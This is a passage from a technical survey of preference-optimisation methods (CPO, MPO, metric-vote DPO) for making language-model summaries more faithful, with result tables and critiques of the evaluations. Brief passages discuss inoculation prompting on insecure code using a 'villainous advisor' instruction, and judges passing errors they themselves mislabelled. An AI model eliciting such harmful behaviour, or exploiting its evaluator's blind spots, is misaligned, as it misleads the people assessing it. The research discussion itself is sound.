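*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) had already used the name for a machine translation method in January 2024, ten months before the summarisation paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference. The method was meant to stop models from producing translations that are adequate but imperfect. Two automatic scorers rated three translations of each source sentence: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by the team's own model, ALMA. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen one, the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, and the third was not used.

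Their loss is a close relative of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) + \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\Big]$$

The first term is the DPO loss without the reference model, which Xu and colleagues removed because running two models takes twice the memory and time. The second is the SFT loss on the chosen translation. Their method therefore still needs preference pairs, which the summarisation method does not.

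| Method | Outputs per training example | Prompts per output | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Two | One | Yes |
| CPO for translation, Xu and colleagues | Two | One | No |
| CPO for summaries, Feng and colleagues | One | Two | No |

The summarisation method seems to have had another name at some stage, since the model is still called DECENT in one sentence of the paper's experiments section and nowhere else in the text. In later work, "CPO" can refer to the translation method instead, as it does in *InPars+* (2025), which applies that method to document retrieval.

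## How Contrastive Preference Optimization compared with supervised fine-tuning and DPO

In 2024, Feng and colleagues published results for eight models they had trained, all dating from 2023 or earlier. Six of these (ChatGLM2, LLaMA2, Koala, Tulu, Vicuna and BLOOMZ) have 6 or 7 billion parameters and could already follow instructions. The other two, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Pythia with 12 billion, had only been pretrained on raw text. ChatGPT and GPT-4 separately judged the summaries, using the same prompt that produced the labels in LESSON. Human raters also compared summaries of 300 test articles.

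### Scores before and after training

The table shows each judge's score before and after training with the full method, which applies the CPO loss to only the weakest layers. Scores run from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't define them further, but they are presumably the share of summaries in which the judge found no false sentence.

| Model | XSum, ChatGPT | XSum, GPT-4 | CNN/DM, ChatGPT | CNN/DM, GPT-4 |
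|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | 0.47 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.42 | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.88 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.89 | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.84 |
| Koala | 0.58 → 0.83 | 0.67 → 0.81 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.84 |
| Tulu | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.91 | 0.80 → 0.86 |
| Vicuna | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 0.76 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.54 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.83 |
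| OPT | 0.12 → 0.80 | 0.22 → 0.86 | 0.62 → 0.84 | 0.53 → 0.92 |
| Pythia | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.35 → 0.72 | 0.53 → 0.87 | 0.34 → 0.86 |

Of the 32 scores, 28 rose. The four that fell were all for LLaMA2 and ChatGLM2, and three of them were on CNN/DM. Feng and colleagues attribute the drops to overfitting. Nearly all the models had already been trained on CNN/DM, so their scores there started high and had further to fall. Training every layer with CPO lowered LLaMA2's scores on that dataset further, to 0.81 and 0.82. For the six models that could already follow instructions, the full method raised scores by an average of about 0.12 on XSum and about 0.06 on CNN/DM.

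OPT and Pythia improved the most, but their gains are weak evidence that training reduced hallucination. Before training, both models often produced web addresses or continued the article, so much of their improvement must have come from learning to write a summary at all.

The paper gives no margins of error. If each score is based on about 300 summaries, a score near 0.8 has a margin of error of four or five points. In that case, Tulu's 10-point gains on XSum are probably real, but BLOOMZ's 4-point gain under ChatGPT could be due to chance.

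### What human raters preferred

Human raters compared two summaries of each article, one from the original model and one from the trained model, without knowing which was which. They chose the more faithful summary or called a tie. Overall, they preferred the trained model's summary in 53% of comparisons and the original model's in 20%, and called a tie in 27%. The human evaluation did not include OPT or Pythia. The last column of the table below shows the average change in the model's four scores from the previous table.

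| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average change in judges' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | 50% | 24% | 26% | +1 point |
| LLaMA2 | 28% | 48% | 24% | +3 points |
| Koala | 50% | 20% | 30% | +14 points |
| Tulu | 56% | 34% | 10% | +10 points |
| Vicuna | 58% | 12% | 30% | +17 points |
| BLOOMZ | 74% | 22% | 4% | +10 points |

Each row probably covers 50 articles, because 300 articles divided among six models makes 50 each, and every percentage for a single model is an even number. LLaMA2's result would then be 14 wins and 12 losses, which is no evidence of improvement. This may still be consistent with the automatic scores, since LLaMA2 improved on XSum but got worse on CNN/DM, and the 300 articles came from both datasets.

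For other models, people and automatic judges agreed less. Vicuna improved most according to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but human raters saw the clearest improvement in BLOOMZ. They also preferred the trained ChatGLM2 about twice as often as the original, although its average score had hardly changed.

Some of these wins were for completeness, because raters were supposed to prefer the more comprehensive summary when both were faithful. In one example, two faithful summaries reported that Pakistan's cricket team could travel to India despite threats from extremists. The winner also mentioned the team's request for special security.

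A separate comparison of content coverage also favoured the trained models, averaging about 41% wins, 43% ties and 17% losses across the six. (The paper's overall bar shows 47% wins, but its three figures total 106%.) Coherence changed less, with 36% wins, 59% ties and 5% losses overall. Feng and colleagues noticed that the trained models wrote in more general terms and suggest that this may partly explain the gains in both faithfulness and coverage. A general statement has fewer details to get wrong, but it may also leave out a date or name that a reader needs, and none of the three comparisons measured that loss directly.

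### Testing the instructions and the penalty separately

No human rater compared CPO with SFT or DPO. For that comparison there are only the scores from ChatGPT and GPT-4, on three models:

| Training | Vicuna | LLaMA2 | BLOOMZ | Mean of the six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.73 |
| SFT | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.74 |
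| Unlikelihood | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoupling | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.73 |
| PPO | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CPO, all layers | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.80 |
| CPO, weakest layers | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.84 |

ChatGPT's score comes first in each pair. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this comparison, and the columns don't all use the same one. The untrained and CPO scores for Vicuna and LLaMA2 match the XSum results from the main experiment, while those for BLOOMZ match the CNN/DM results. This doesn't affect comparisons within a column. The means can also be compared with one another because each combines the same mix of datasets, but they are only a rough guide.

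SFT here uses only the faithful summaries. "Decoupling" adds the false sentences under the internal instruction, without any penalty. Unlikelihood training penalises hallucinations but has no second instruction. Together with CPO on all layers, these cover every combination of the method's two main ingredients:

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction | SFT: 0.76 | Unlikelihood: 0.73 |
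| Two instructions | Decoupling: 0.73 | CPO, all layers: 0.80 |

The second instruction didn't help by itself. Decoupling scored above SFT in two of the six comparisons and below it in four, and its mean score was no better than the untrained models'. Similarly, in the question-answering experiments that inspired CPO, learning to give a second answer from memory added almost nothing. The penalty didn't help by itself either, but adding it to the two instructions raised all six scores, by 7 points on average.

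One possible reason is that, without a penalty, the false sentences also became more probable under the almost identical contextual instruction.

It is still surprising that a penalty with a weight of 0.05 would matter so much. The penalty may matter more late in training, because the incentive fades as the model becomes confident. If a token from a faithful summary has a probability of 0.98 under the contextual instruction, the incentive pushes its score up with a strength of only 0.02. If the same token has a probability of 0.9 under the internal instruction, the penalty pushes its score down with a strength of 0.045.

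Chance could also account for part of the pattern. Feng and colleagues give one score per judge for each setting and do not appear to have repeated the training runs. The judges sometimes disagree about whether a method helped. After contrastive learning, Vicuna's score rose by 20 points with ChatGPT as the judge and fell by 5 with GPT-4. The unlikelihood baseline also uses a loss from earlier work, so its penalty may not have the same weight as CPO's. In CPO's favour, it was the only objective in the larger table to raise all six scores. The paper's claim that every strategy improved on the untrained model is wrong, as even SFT lowered LLaMA2's score from 0.78 to 0.74 with GPT-4 as the judge.

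### How close DPO came

On LLaMA2, DPO scored 0.83 and 0.89, almost the same as the 0.84 and 0.89 of the full method, which uses CPO to train only the weakest layers. Across the three models, DPO's mean equalled that of CPO on all layers. CPO therefore beat DPO on average only when it was limited to the weakest layers, and nobody tested DPO or SFT with the same limit. Without those runs, it is unclear whether CPO has the better objective or benefited from training fewer layers.

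Feng and colleagues suggest that judging which of two whole summaries is better may be too complex a task for training, which would favour CPO's sentence labels. Their DPO results don't support this. They also don't describe how they built the preference pairs, which strongly affect how DPO performs.

A fairer comparison uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. With LoRA, the mean score was 0.73 for SFT, 0.76 for DPO and 0.78 for CPO. These results favour CPO, but its 0.02 lead over DPO is too small to show conclusively that it is the better method.

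The test of how many layers to train is also inconclusive. Training Vicuna's two weakest layers gave scores of 0.84 from ChatGPT and 0.79 from GPT-4, while training the weakest eight gave 0.76 and 0.82. The paper's explanation is that training too few layers leaves the model undertrained and training too many causes overfitting. But training all the layers gave 0.84 and 0.78, better than the weakest 16 under both judges, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Training even four random layers produced most of Vicuna's improvement.

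### When the labeller is also the judge

ChatGPT and GPT-4 labelled the summaries used to train the CPO model, then separately judged the results. Each had a balanced accuracy below 70% as a judge.

A judge's low accuracy alone would tend to make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge passes 95% of faithful summaries and 55% of unfaithful ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 70%. If 57.5% of a model's summaries are faithful, the judge passes 78% of all its summaries, the same as GPT-4's score for the untrained LLaMA2 on XSum. The share of faithful summaries would have to rise by 27.5 points, to 85%, for the score to rise by 11 points to 89%, the score after training.

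That calculation assumes that the judge is just as likely to miss an error after training as before. Training on the judge's own labels could make this assumption false. If GPT-4 overlooks a certain kind of error, it labels sentences with that error as faithful, CPO trains the model to write them, and GPT-4 passes them again in the test. In the same example, the score would also reach 0.89 if the share of faithful summaries stayed at 57.5% and the judge passed 80% of the unfaithful ones instead of 55%, so we can't tell from the scores whether the summaries became more faithful.

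The judges may also favour models trained on their own writing. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language-model judges were biased towards models trained on text from the judge itself or a related model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote about half of LESSON's faithful summaries, so the trained models learned partly from their judges' writing. This bias could inflate the gains over untrained models. It should affect the comparison between SFT and CPO less, since both learn from the same faithful summaries.

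The human comparison is the best protection against these problems. Its margin of 53% to 20% makes it unlikely that the improvement over untrained models is entirely an artefact of the judges. There is no human comparison to confirm CPO's lead over SFT and DPO.

In a more recent experiment, the preference labels and the final evaluation came from different sources. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had models turn hospital notes into discharge instructions for patients. An automatic detector flagged unsupported content and the model revised its summary. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revision to the original. Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each summary counted the hallucinations. For Llama-3.1-8B, they found 29 before training, 57 after SFT on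 clinician-written references, and 15 after the best version of the preference training.

In the clinicians' count, unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions of the notes stayed at 8. MedCAT, the detector behind this version, links medical terms in the summary to those in the notes, so it could miss a contradiction about a condition that both texts mention. If MedCAT had also been the judge, the training might have looked more successful than it was. The counts are small, but they illustrate how an independent judge can catch errors that the detector might miss.

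### Other uses of instructions to be unfaithful

No independent replication of CPO appears to have been published. Other work on summaries has instructed models to write unfaithful text, but mostly to train a different model, which never has to follow the instruction itself.

In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a clinical note with its reference summary and asked for a plausible version of the summary containing hallucinations. The models first listed their edits, each adding or omitting something, and then wrote the new summary. In the resulting preference pair, the reference was the chosen summary and the hallucinated version was the rejected one.

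A doctor and two medical students checked these lists for ten samples. They accepted about 54% of GPT-4's edits and 33% of GPT-3.5's as real hallucinations. The shares are lower under a strict definition of faithfulness, because omitting an important fact doesn't make the remaining statements unfaithful. Accepted additions made up 18.5% of GPT-4's edits. A model asked for an unfaithful summary therefore may not produce one. CPO avoids this problem in its training data because LESSON's errors come from models that were meant to summarise faithfully, but those errors still have to be labelled correctly.

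Mishra and colleagues also tried a loss called SALT, which lines up the two summaries and penalises only the words unique to the rejected one. In the ferry example, SALT would penalise only "Sunday", whereas CPO penalises the whole sentence. SALT raised Llama 2's factuality score by 2.04% and DPO raised it by 1.35%, both small gains.

More specific instructions may produce errors more reliably. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) uses a separate prompt for each of five error types. For one type, the model finds a sentence's main clause and changes its predicate or object so that it no longer agrees with the source. The paper uses the altered summaries to train evaluators rather than summarisers. *TrueBrief* (2026) inserts errors into good summaries to make rejected examples for training small summarisers.

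The closest design to CPO's pair of instructions comes from question answering. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) gives a model the same passage and question but instructs it either to follow the passage or to rely on prior knowledge. If the passage calls London the capital of France, the right answer is "London" under the first instruction and "Paris" under the second. As in the question-answering experiments behind CPO, the answer shows whether the model used the passage or its prior knowledge, whereas an inconsistent summary can't show which one the model used.

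Research on inoculation prompting, which trains models on bad answers under instructions that request them, helps explain why decoupling didn't beat SFT. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction limited the harm from training on unwanted behaviour, compared with training on the same behaviour without it. In the CPO experiment, the SFT data didn't include the false sentences, so there was no such harm to limit.

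A weak internal instruction may also have contributed. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code and found that instructions describing the unwanted behaviour reduced its spread, while a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the behaviour did not. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to elicit the behaviour they described, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests. Its researchers generated ten rewordings of one instruction and kept the most effective, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". A similar search might find a stronger instruction for producing inconsistent summaries, perhaps one that names the kinds of error wanted.

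## Model-based Preference Optimization: preferring beam search over random sampling

A model can also write worse summaries without being told to, if it draws each word at random instead of searching for the most probable text. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) used this difference to build preference pairs in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*. In their method, MPO, one model summarises each source twice, once by beam search and once by random sampling, and DPO trains it to prefer the beam-search summary. Nobody reads or scores the summaries, so making a pair takes only computing time.

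### The decoding rule

Beam search builds a summary token by token while keeping several partial versions, six in this case. At each step, it extends every version and keeps the six most probable results. It then returns the most probable complete summary it found.

Temperature sampling divides the model's raw scores by a temperature, converts them to probabilities, and draws each token at random according to those probabilities. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even. Choi and colleagues used 1.0 for Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B but 5.0 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters.

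A temperature of 5.0 is extreme. If the best next token scores 15 points above each of 50,000 others, the model picks it about 98% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. At 5.0, the gap shrinks to 3 points and the model picks that token about once in 2,500 draws, so most of the output is close to gibberish. On TL;DR, GPT-J's beam-search summaries had an AlignScore of 89.19, compared with 57.68 for samples at 1.0 and 24.66 at 5.0.

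The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the reference summaries in the dataset's training split.
2. Generate one beam-search summary and one sampled summary for each source in the validation split, which has about 6,450 posts for TL;DR and 11,300 articles for XSum.
3. Mark the beam-search summary as chosen and the sampled one as rejected.
4. Train with DPO for one pass through these pairs, with $\beta = 0.5$ and the fine-tuned model as the reference model.

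The premise that beam search is more faithful than random sampling comes from Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), who had people rate summaries by BART in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*. On CNN/DM, the raters found no factual error in 98.0% of beam-search summaries and 81.5% of those from nucleus sampling, which draws only from the more probable tokens. On XSum, the shares were 43.5% and 32.0%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, reached 45.0% on XSum, but with 200 summaries per method, its small lead over beam search could easily be chance.

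### One correct label and one wrong one

Suppose that for the ferry article, after "The Aurora sailed from Bergen on", the model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.80 and "Sunday" 0.15. Beam search will probably return the summary with "Monday", while sampling at temperature 1.0 writes "Sunday" in 15% of draws. In those draws, the true summary is chosen and the false one is rejected, so DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the two words, as intended.

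With $\beta$ at 0.5, a pair loses influence sooner than it would at 0.1. If the chosen summary's log-ratio reaches $+2$ and the rejected one's reaches $-3$, the margin is 2.5 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.5 with $\beta = 0.1$, so the gradient weight drops to 0.08 rather than 0.38.

Now suppose the model has learned from its reference summaries to add background details. Its most probable summary may be "The Aurora sailed from Bergen, Norway's second-largest city, on Monday", while the random sample is "The Aurora left Bergen on Monday with 210 passengers". Only the sampled summary is faithful, but the rule still labels it as rejected. DPO then raises the probability of the unsupported detail.

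Based on the XSum ratings by Wan and colleagues, if errors in the two summaries were independent, roughly 30% of pairs would have a faithful chosen summary and an unfaithful rejected one, and roughly 18% would have the reverse. In the other 52%, both summaries would be faithful or both unfaithful. Some articles are harder to summarise faithfully than others, which should lower the 30% and the 18% by the same number of percentage points.

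Sampling at a temperature of 5.0 avoids nearly all wrong labels, because gibberish is seldom faithful. But the two texts then also differ in fluency, topic and much else, so the pair contains little information specific to faithfulness. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, instead correct the labels with automatic measures. Their figures also suggest that the rule of preferring beam search suits newer models less well. On TL;DR, GPT-J's AlignScore was 89.6 with beam search and 60.3 with sampling, while LLaMA-3.2's was 91.4 with beam search and 83.7 with sampling. As the gap narrows, the rule probably mislabels more pairs.

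### Results for GPT-J on TL;DR

| Training | AlignScore, beam search | AlignScore, greedy | FactCC, beam search | Response ratio, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89.21 | 83.54 | 64.18 | 81.2% |
| More SFT on references | 87.29 | 82.30 | 61.50 | 93.8% |
| PPO on human preferences | 83.10 | 75.88 | 54.40 | 100.0% |
| DPO on human preferences | 88.12 | 82.55 | 61.70 | 98.3% |
| SFT on chosen summaries only | 89.90 | 82.04 | 76.58 | 66.8% |
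| MPO | 91.61 | 86.82 | 72.10 | 99.9% |

MPO had the highest AlignScore under both decoding methods. AlignScore wasn't used to make the preference pairs, so the lead doesn't come from training on the metric.

The two models trained on human preferences, one with DPO and the other with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, both scored below plain SFT. This fits the tendency of raters to overlook unsupported details. The DPO model scored 3.49 points lower than MPO, even though it had many more pairs to learn from because the human dataset has several per post. Choi and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but their test covers variation between posts, not between training runs, and they ran each experiment only once.

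### What the rejected summaries add

The model trained only on the chosen summaries gained 0.69 points over SFT with beam search, and MPO gained 2.40, so most of MPO's improvement depended on the contrast with rejected summaries. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that contrast, because removing the rejected summaries also meant replacing the DPO loss, which uses a reference model, with the SFT loss.

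The ranking reverses on FactCC, where the chosen-only model scored 76.58 and MPO scored 72.10. MPO scored higher on two other measures that compare the summary with the source, BARTScore and BS-FACT. BARTScore uses the probability that a BART model assigns to the summary, and BS-FACT compares the words' vectors.

The response ratios, presumably the share of posts for which a model wrote any summary, complicate the comparison. With beam search, the chosen-only model responded to only 66.8% of posts. If its scores cover only those posts, it may have skipped the hard ones. With greedy decoding, both models responded to over 99% of posts. MPO's lead on AlignScore then grew to 4.78 points, but the chosen-only model still led on FactCC, by 64.48 to 59.39, so missing summaries can't explain why the measures disagree. AlignScore is probably the better guide because FactCC was trained on artificial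 errors, but neither is accurate enough to show which model is more faithful.

The model learned little from the chosen summaries alone, presumably because they are its own most probable outputs, so training on them mostly reinforces what it would have written anyway. The rejected summaries may also have a disproportionate effect on the DPO loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that the loss depends on logarithms of probabilities, which can let the rejected response dominate training even when the chosen one is becoming more probable.

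### Mistral and LLaMA2

The next table gives AlignScore with beam search for all three models.

| Dataset and model | SFT | More SFT on references | Chosen only | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.21 | 87.29 | 89.90 | 91.61 |
| TL;DR, Mistral | 87.85 | 86.66 | 83.96 | 92.12 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA2 | 84.92 | 87.93 | 81.10 | 85.33 |
| XSum, GPT-J | 64.01 | 62.47 | 66.42 | 65.26 |
| XSum, Mistral | 66.31 | 64.99 | 63.74 | 68.58 |
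| XSum, LLaMA2 | 65.80 | 67.20 | 46.96 | 67.31 |

MPO improved on SFT in all six rows, by 2.0 points on average. With greedy decoding, the average gain was 3.2 points. On TL;DR, the trained Mistral scored 89.39 with greedy decoding, better than the 87.85 it had reached with beam search before MPO. This is useful because summarising the test posts took about an hour and a half with greedy decoding and five hours with beam search. MPO seems to work partly by training a model to produce, with greedy decoding, summaries that it could previously produce only with beam search.

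Training on chosen summaries alone was much less dependable. It lowered the score in four of the six rows, including by almost 19 points for LLaMA2 on XSum. It beat MPO only for GPT-J on XSum, and with greedy decoding it scored lower there too, at 40.71 against MPO's 54.39.

LLaMA2 on TL;DR is the weakest case for MPO. MPO raised its score by only 0.41 points, while more SFT on reference summaries raised it by 3.01, to 87.93. The extra SFT lowered both other models' scores on the same dataset, so its success here is hard to explain. Its advantage over MPO also depended on beam search, since both methods scored 78.03 with greedy decoding. Across the five decoding methods Choi and colleagues tried with this LLaMA2 model, MPO's gains ranged from 0.10 to 0.74 points. Switching the original model from greedy decoding to beam search raised its score by 7.24 points.

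### What GPT-3.5 and human raters preferred

GPT-3.5 compared GPT-J's TL;DR summaries for overall quality, leaving out posts on which both models had written the same text.

| MPO compared with | Wins, greedy | Wins, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.30% | 59.36% |
| DPO on human preferences | 50.27% | 47.30% |

Each figure comes from more than 5,000 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 1.3 points. MPO clearly beat SFT with beam search and clearly lost to DPO with beam search. The greedy results are close to ties. Choi and colleagues suggest that MPO's summaries are more faithful but may be less fluent, which would make MPO win less often when a judge considers overall quality.

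The design of the human evaluation makes it a test of AlignScore rather than a comparison of MPO and DPO on human preferences. Choi and colleagues selected 50 posts for which AlignScore rated MPO's summary above 0.5 and DPO's at or below it, and 50 for which the ratings were reversed. Ten students at their university judged ten posts each. They preferred MPO's summary for 35 of the posts in the first group and 16 in the second.

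MPO's overall win rate of 51% is not very useful for comparing the two models, because the sample was chosen so that AlignScore favoured each one on half the posts. The raters' agreement with AlignScore, on 69 of 100 posts, is more useful. That rate is better than chance but far from reliable, considering that the sample excluded posts where both scores fell on the same side of 0.5.

The students also marked which summaries were inconsistent with the post. They marked only MPO's summary for 29 posts, only DPO's for 36, both for 25 and neither for 10. Choi and colleagues call DPO significantly worse on this question, but a split of 36 to 29 could easily arise by chance.

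### Other decoding pairs

Choi and colleagues also trained GPT-J on TL;DR with different combinations of chosen and rejected summaries:

| Chosen | Rejected | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no pairs | | 89.21 | 26.74 |
| Beam search | Sampling at 5.0 | 91.61 | 26.10 |
| Greedy | Sampling at 5.0 | 90.57 | 26.87 |
| Sampling at 5.0 | Beam search | 87.59 | 27.24 |
| Beam search | Greedy | 51.96 | 0.87 |

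The fourth row is surprising because training GPT-J to prefer near-gibberish to its own best summaries lowered its score by only 1.62 points. The likely reason is that gibberish is so improbable to begin with. If a random text has a log-probability of $-600$, raising it to $-590$ gives it a log-ratio of $+10$. That is more than enough to satisfy the DPO loss, but the model will still almost never generate that text.

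Even when the labels are the right way round, the model can reduce the loss by making gibberish less probable, without learning much about which plausible summaries are faithful. This may partly explain why MPO's gains are modest. There is no result for GPT-J with rejected summaries sampled at temperature 1.0, which would have been closer to errors the model might make.

Training on pairs of beam-search and greedy summaries failed. The model's output had a ROUGE-L of 0.87 out of 100, which means it had almost no words in common with the reference summaries. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the paired summaries. Beam-search and greedy summaries had a ROUGE-L of 43.24 with each other, compared with 7.40 for beam-search and sampled summaries. *DPO-Shift* (2025) likewise links similar pairs to both responses losing probability to other texts.

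Similarity can't be the whole explanation. When Ye and colleagues trained BART on XSum to prefer beam search to greedy decoding, its AlignScore also fell, from 61.9 to 36.3. But pairs made from the best and second-best beam-search outputs were even more alike, and training on them left the score at 62.0. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong labels, which are common when neither decoding method is much more faithful than the other.

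MPO worked better when the chosen summaries came from lookahead, a decoding method Wan and colleagues had developed earlier. Lookahead provisionally completes the summary at each step and favours tokens that lead to a faithful ending, as judged by BS-FACT. On XSum, BART scored 61.86 after SFT, 66.42 after standard MPO, and 68.85 after MPO with lookahead summaries. Lookahead alone, with no preference training, scored 67.78. It is slow, at about three seconds per summary, so it may be worth training its effect into the model. But this version of MPO needs an external measure of faithfulness, and not needing one is among MPO's main attractions.

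### Repeated training and copying

Choi and colleagues also ran MPO for three rounds. In each new round, the latest model generated the chosen summaries with beam search, and the original SFT model generated the rejected ones. They lowered the sampling temperature from 5.0 to 3.0 and then 1.0 to make the chosen and rejected summaries harder to tell apart.

AlignScore rose from round to round, but the summaries also copied more from the posts. In one post, the writer wanted to become an anaesthesiologist and asked what the process was like. The first-round summary partly paraphrased the request, while the third-round summary opened with the post's title, word for word.

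Choi and colleagues think the copying began with the SFT model, whose beam-search summaries were already slightly extractive, meaning that they reused wording from the source. Each round then rewarded copying again. Copying is an easy way to raise AlignScore, but abstractive summarisation is meant to put the source into new words.

Summaries can become more faithful without much more copying. When Wan and colleagues added lookahead to beam search, the share of XSum summaries that people rated free of errors rose by about 30% in relative terms, while a measure of abstractiveness fell by about 7%. Choi and colleagues have no comparable human ratings for their repeated rounds, so copying could account for much of the later improvement.

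## Preference labels from factuality metrics that agree

Always labelling the beam search summary as the better one mislabels many pairs in which the two summaries are about equally good. Ye and colleagues instead score both summaries with two automatic metrics and train only on pairs where both metrics give the same summary the higher score. They also use pairs with very similar wording, although Choi and colleagues had attributed the failure of such pairs to their similarity. Ye and colleagues published the method in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026.

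### From two summaries to a label

The procedure needs source documents but no reference summaries or human raters:

1. Summarise each source by beam search and keep the most probable summary. Pair it with either the second most probable summary from the same search or the summary from greedy decoding.
2. Score both summaries against the source with SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv.
3. For each metric, record only which summary scored higher. This is the metric's vote.
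4. Discard the pair if the votes differ.
5. Train with DPO on the remaining pairs, with the higher-scoring summary as the chosen one.

SummaC-Conv tests whether source sentences entail the summary. SBERTScore, which Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024) introduced in *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, measures similarity instead. A pretrained model turns every sentence into a vector, and the score is

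$$\text{SBERTScore}(S,D) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\, \max_{d \in D}\, \cos(s,d),$$

where $S$ is the set of summary sentences, $D$ is the set of source sentences, and $\cos(s,d)$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors. Summaries in XSum and TL;DR are usually one sentence long, so the score is simply the similarity between that sentence and the closest one in the source.

On nine sets of human-labelled news summaries, SBERTScore averaged 77.9% balanced accuracy. It ran about three times as fast as SummaC and 30 times as fast as QuestEval, a metric based on question answering. However, it handles negation poorly. In a small test, it rated a sentence about liking rainy days about as similar to its own negation as to a remark about listening to music on such days.

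Ye and colleagues left out question-answering metrics because they are slow and need a question generator trained on the same dataset, which TL;DR doesn't have.

### Three pairs with invented scores

Each pair below gives two possible summaries of the ferry article, which reports that the Aurora left Bergen on Monday after weekend engine repairs. The scores are invented, and the first summary's score comes first.

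| First summary | Second summary | SBERTScore | SummaC-Conv | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Aurora left Bergen on Monday after engine repairs. | The Aurora left Bergen on Sunday after engine repairs. | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.28 | Kept, first chosen |
| The Aurora left Bergen, Norway's second-largest city, on Monday. | The Aurora left Bergen on Monday. | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.42 / 0.88 | Kept, second chosen |
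| The Aurora left Bergen after its engine repairs. | The Aurora left Bergen before its engine repairs. | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.63 / 0.30 | Discarded |

If the first summary in each row is the top beam-search output, the fixed rule mislabels the pair about Norway's second-largest city, while the metrics label it correctly. In the "after" and "before" pair, SummaC-Conv prefers the true summary, but the filter discards its correct label. If SBERTScore can't distinguish such summaries, its preference is close to random, so the filter keeps about half of these pairs, all with SummaC-Conv's label. A weakness in only one of the metrics therefore reduces the amount of training data but doesn't add wrong labels.

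Votes also avoid the problem of combining scores on different scales, because a vote depends only on which score is higher. In the discarded pair, the two SBERTScores differ by 0.01 and the two SummaC-Conv scores by 0.33, so SummaC-Conv would determine which summary had the higher simple average. A developer could give SBERTScore more weight, but would have to find a suitable weight and might need a new one for each model or dataset.

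The disadvantage is that the procedure sets no minimum difference, and a difference of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.43. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a stricter approach for long answers to questions, where the two answers in each DPO pair must differ enough in factual precision for the model to learn from the contrast.

Ye and colleagues also tried using the metrics' scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model often lost abilities it already had unless both it and the metric were large, which made training extremely expensive. They published no results from these early trials, but report that this loss never happened with their DPO method.

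### Why the summaries should be similar

As the DPO gradient implies, the model learns about the day and little else from the pair with "Monday" and "Sunday", while it can also learn differences in length or style from a less similar pair.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives an example of this problem. More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so training with DPO can lead the model to write much shorter answers. Choosing pairs of similar length helped. Pairs with similar wording reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the easiest way to correct an extrinsic hallucination is to delete it. The chosen summary in the second ferry pair is shorter for that reason.

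To decide which summaries to pair, Ye and colleagues measured the AlignScore of each decoding method before preference training:

| Dataset and model | Beam search, first | Beam search, second | Greedy | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 61.9 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 19.2 |
| XSum, GPT-J | 59.7 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
| XSum, LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 | 85.3 | 83.6 | 67.3 |
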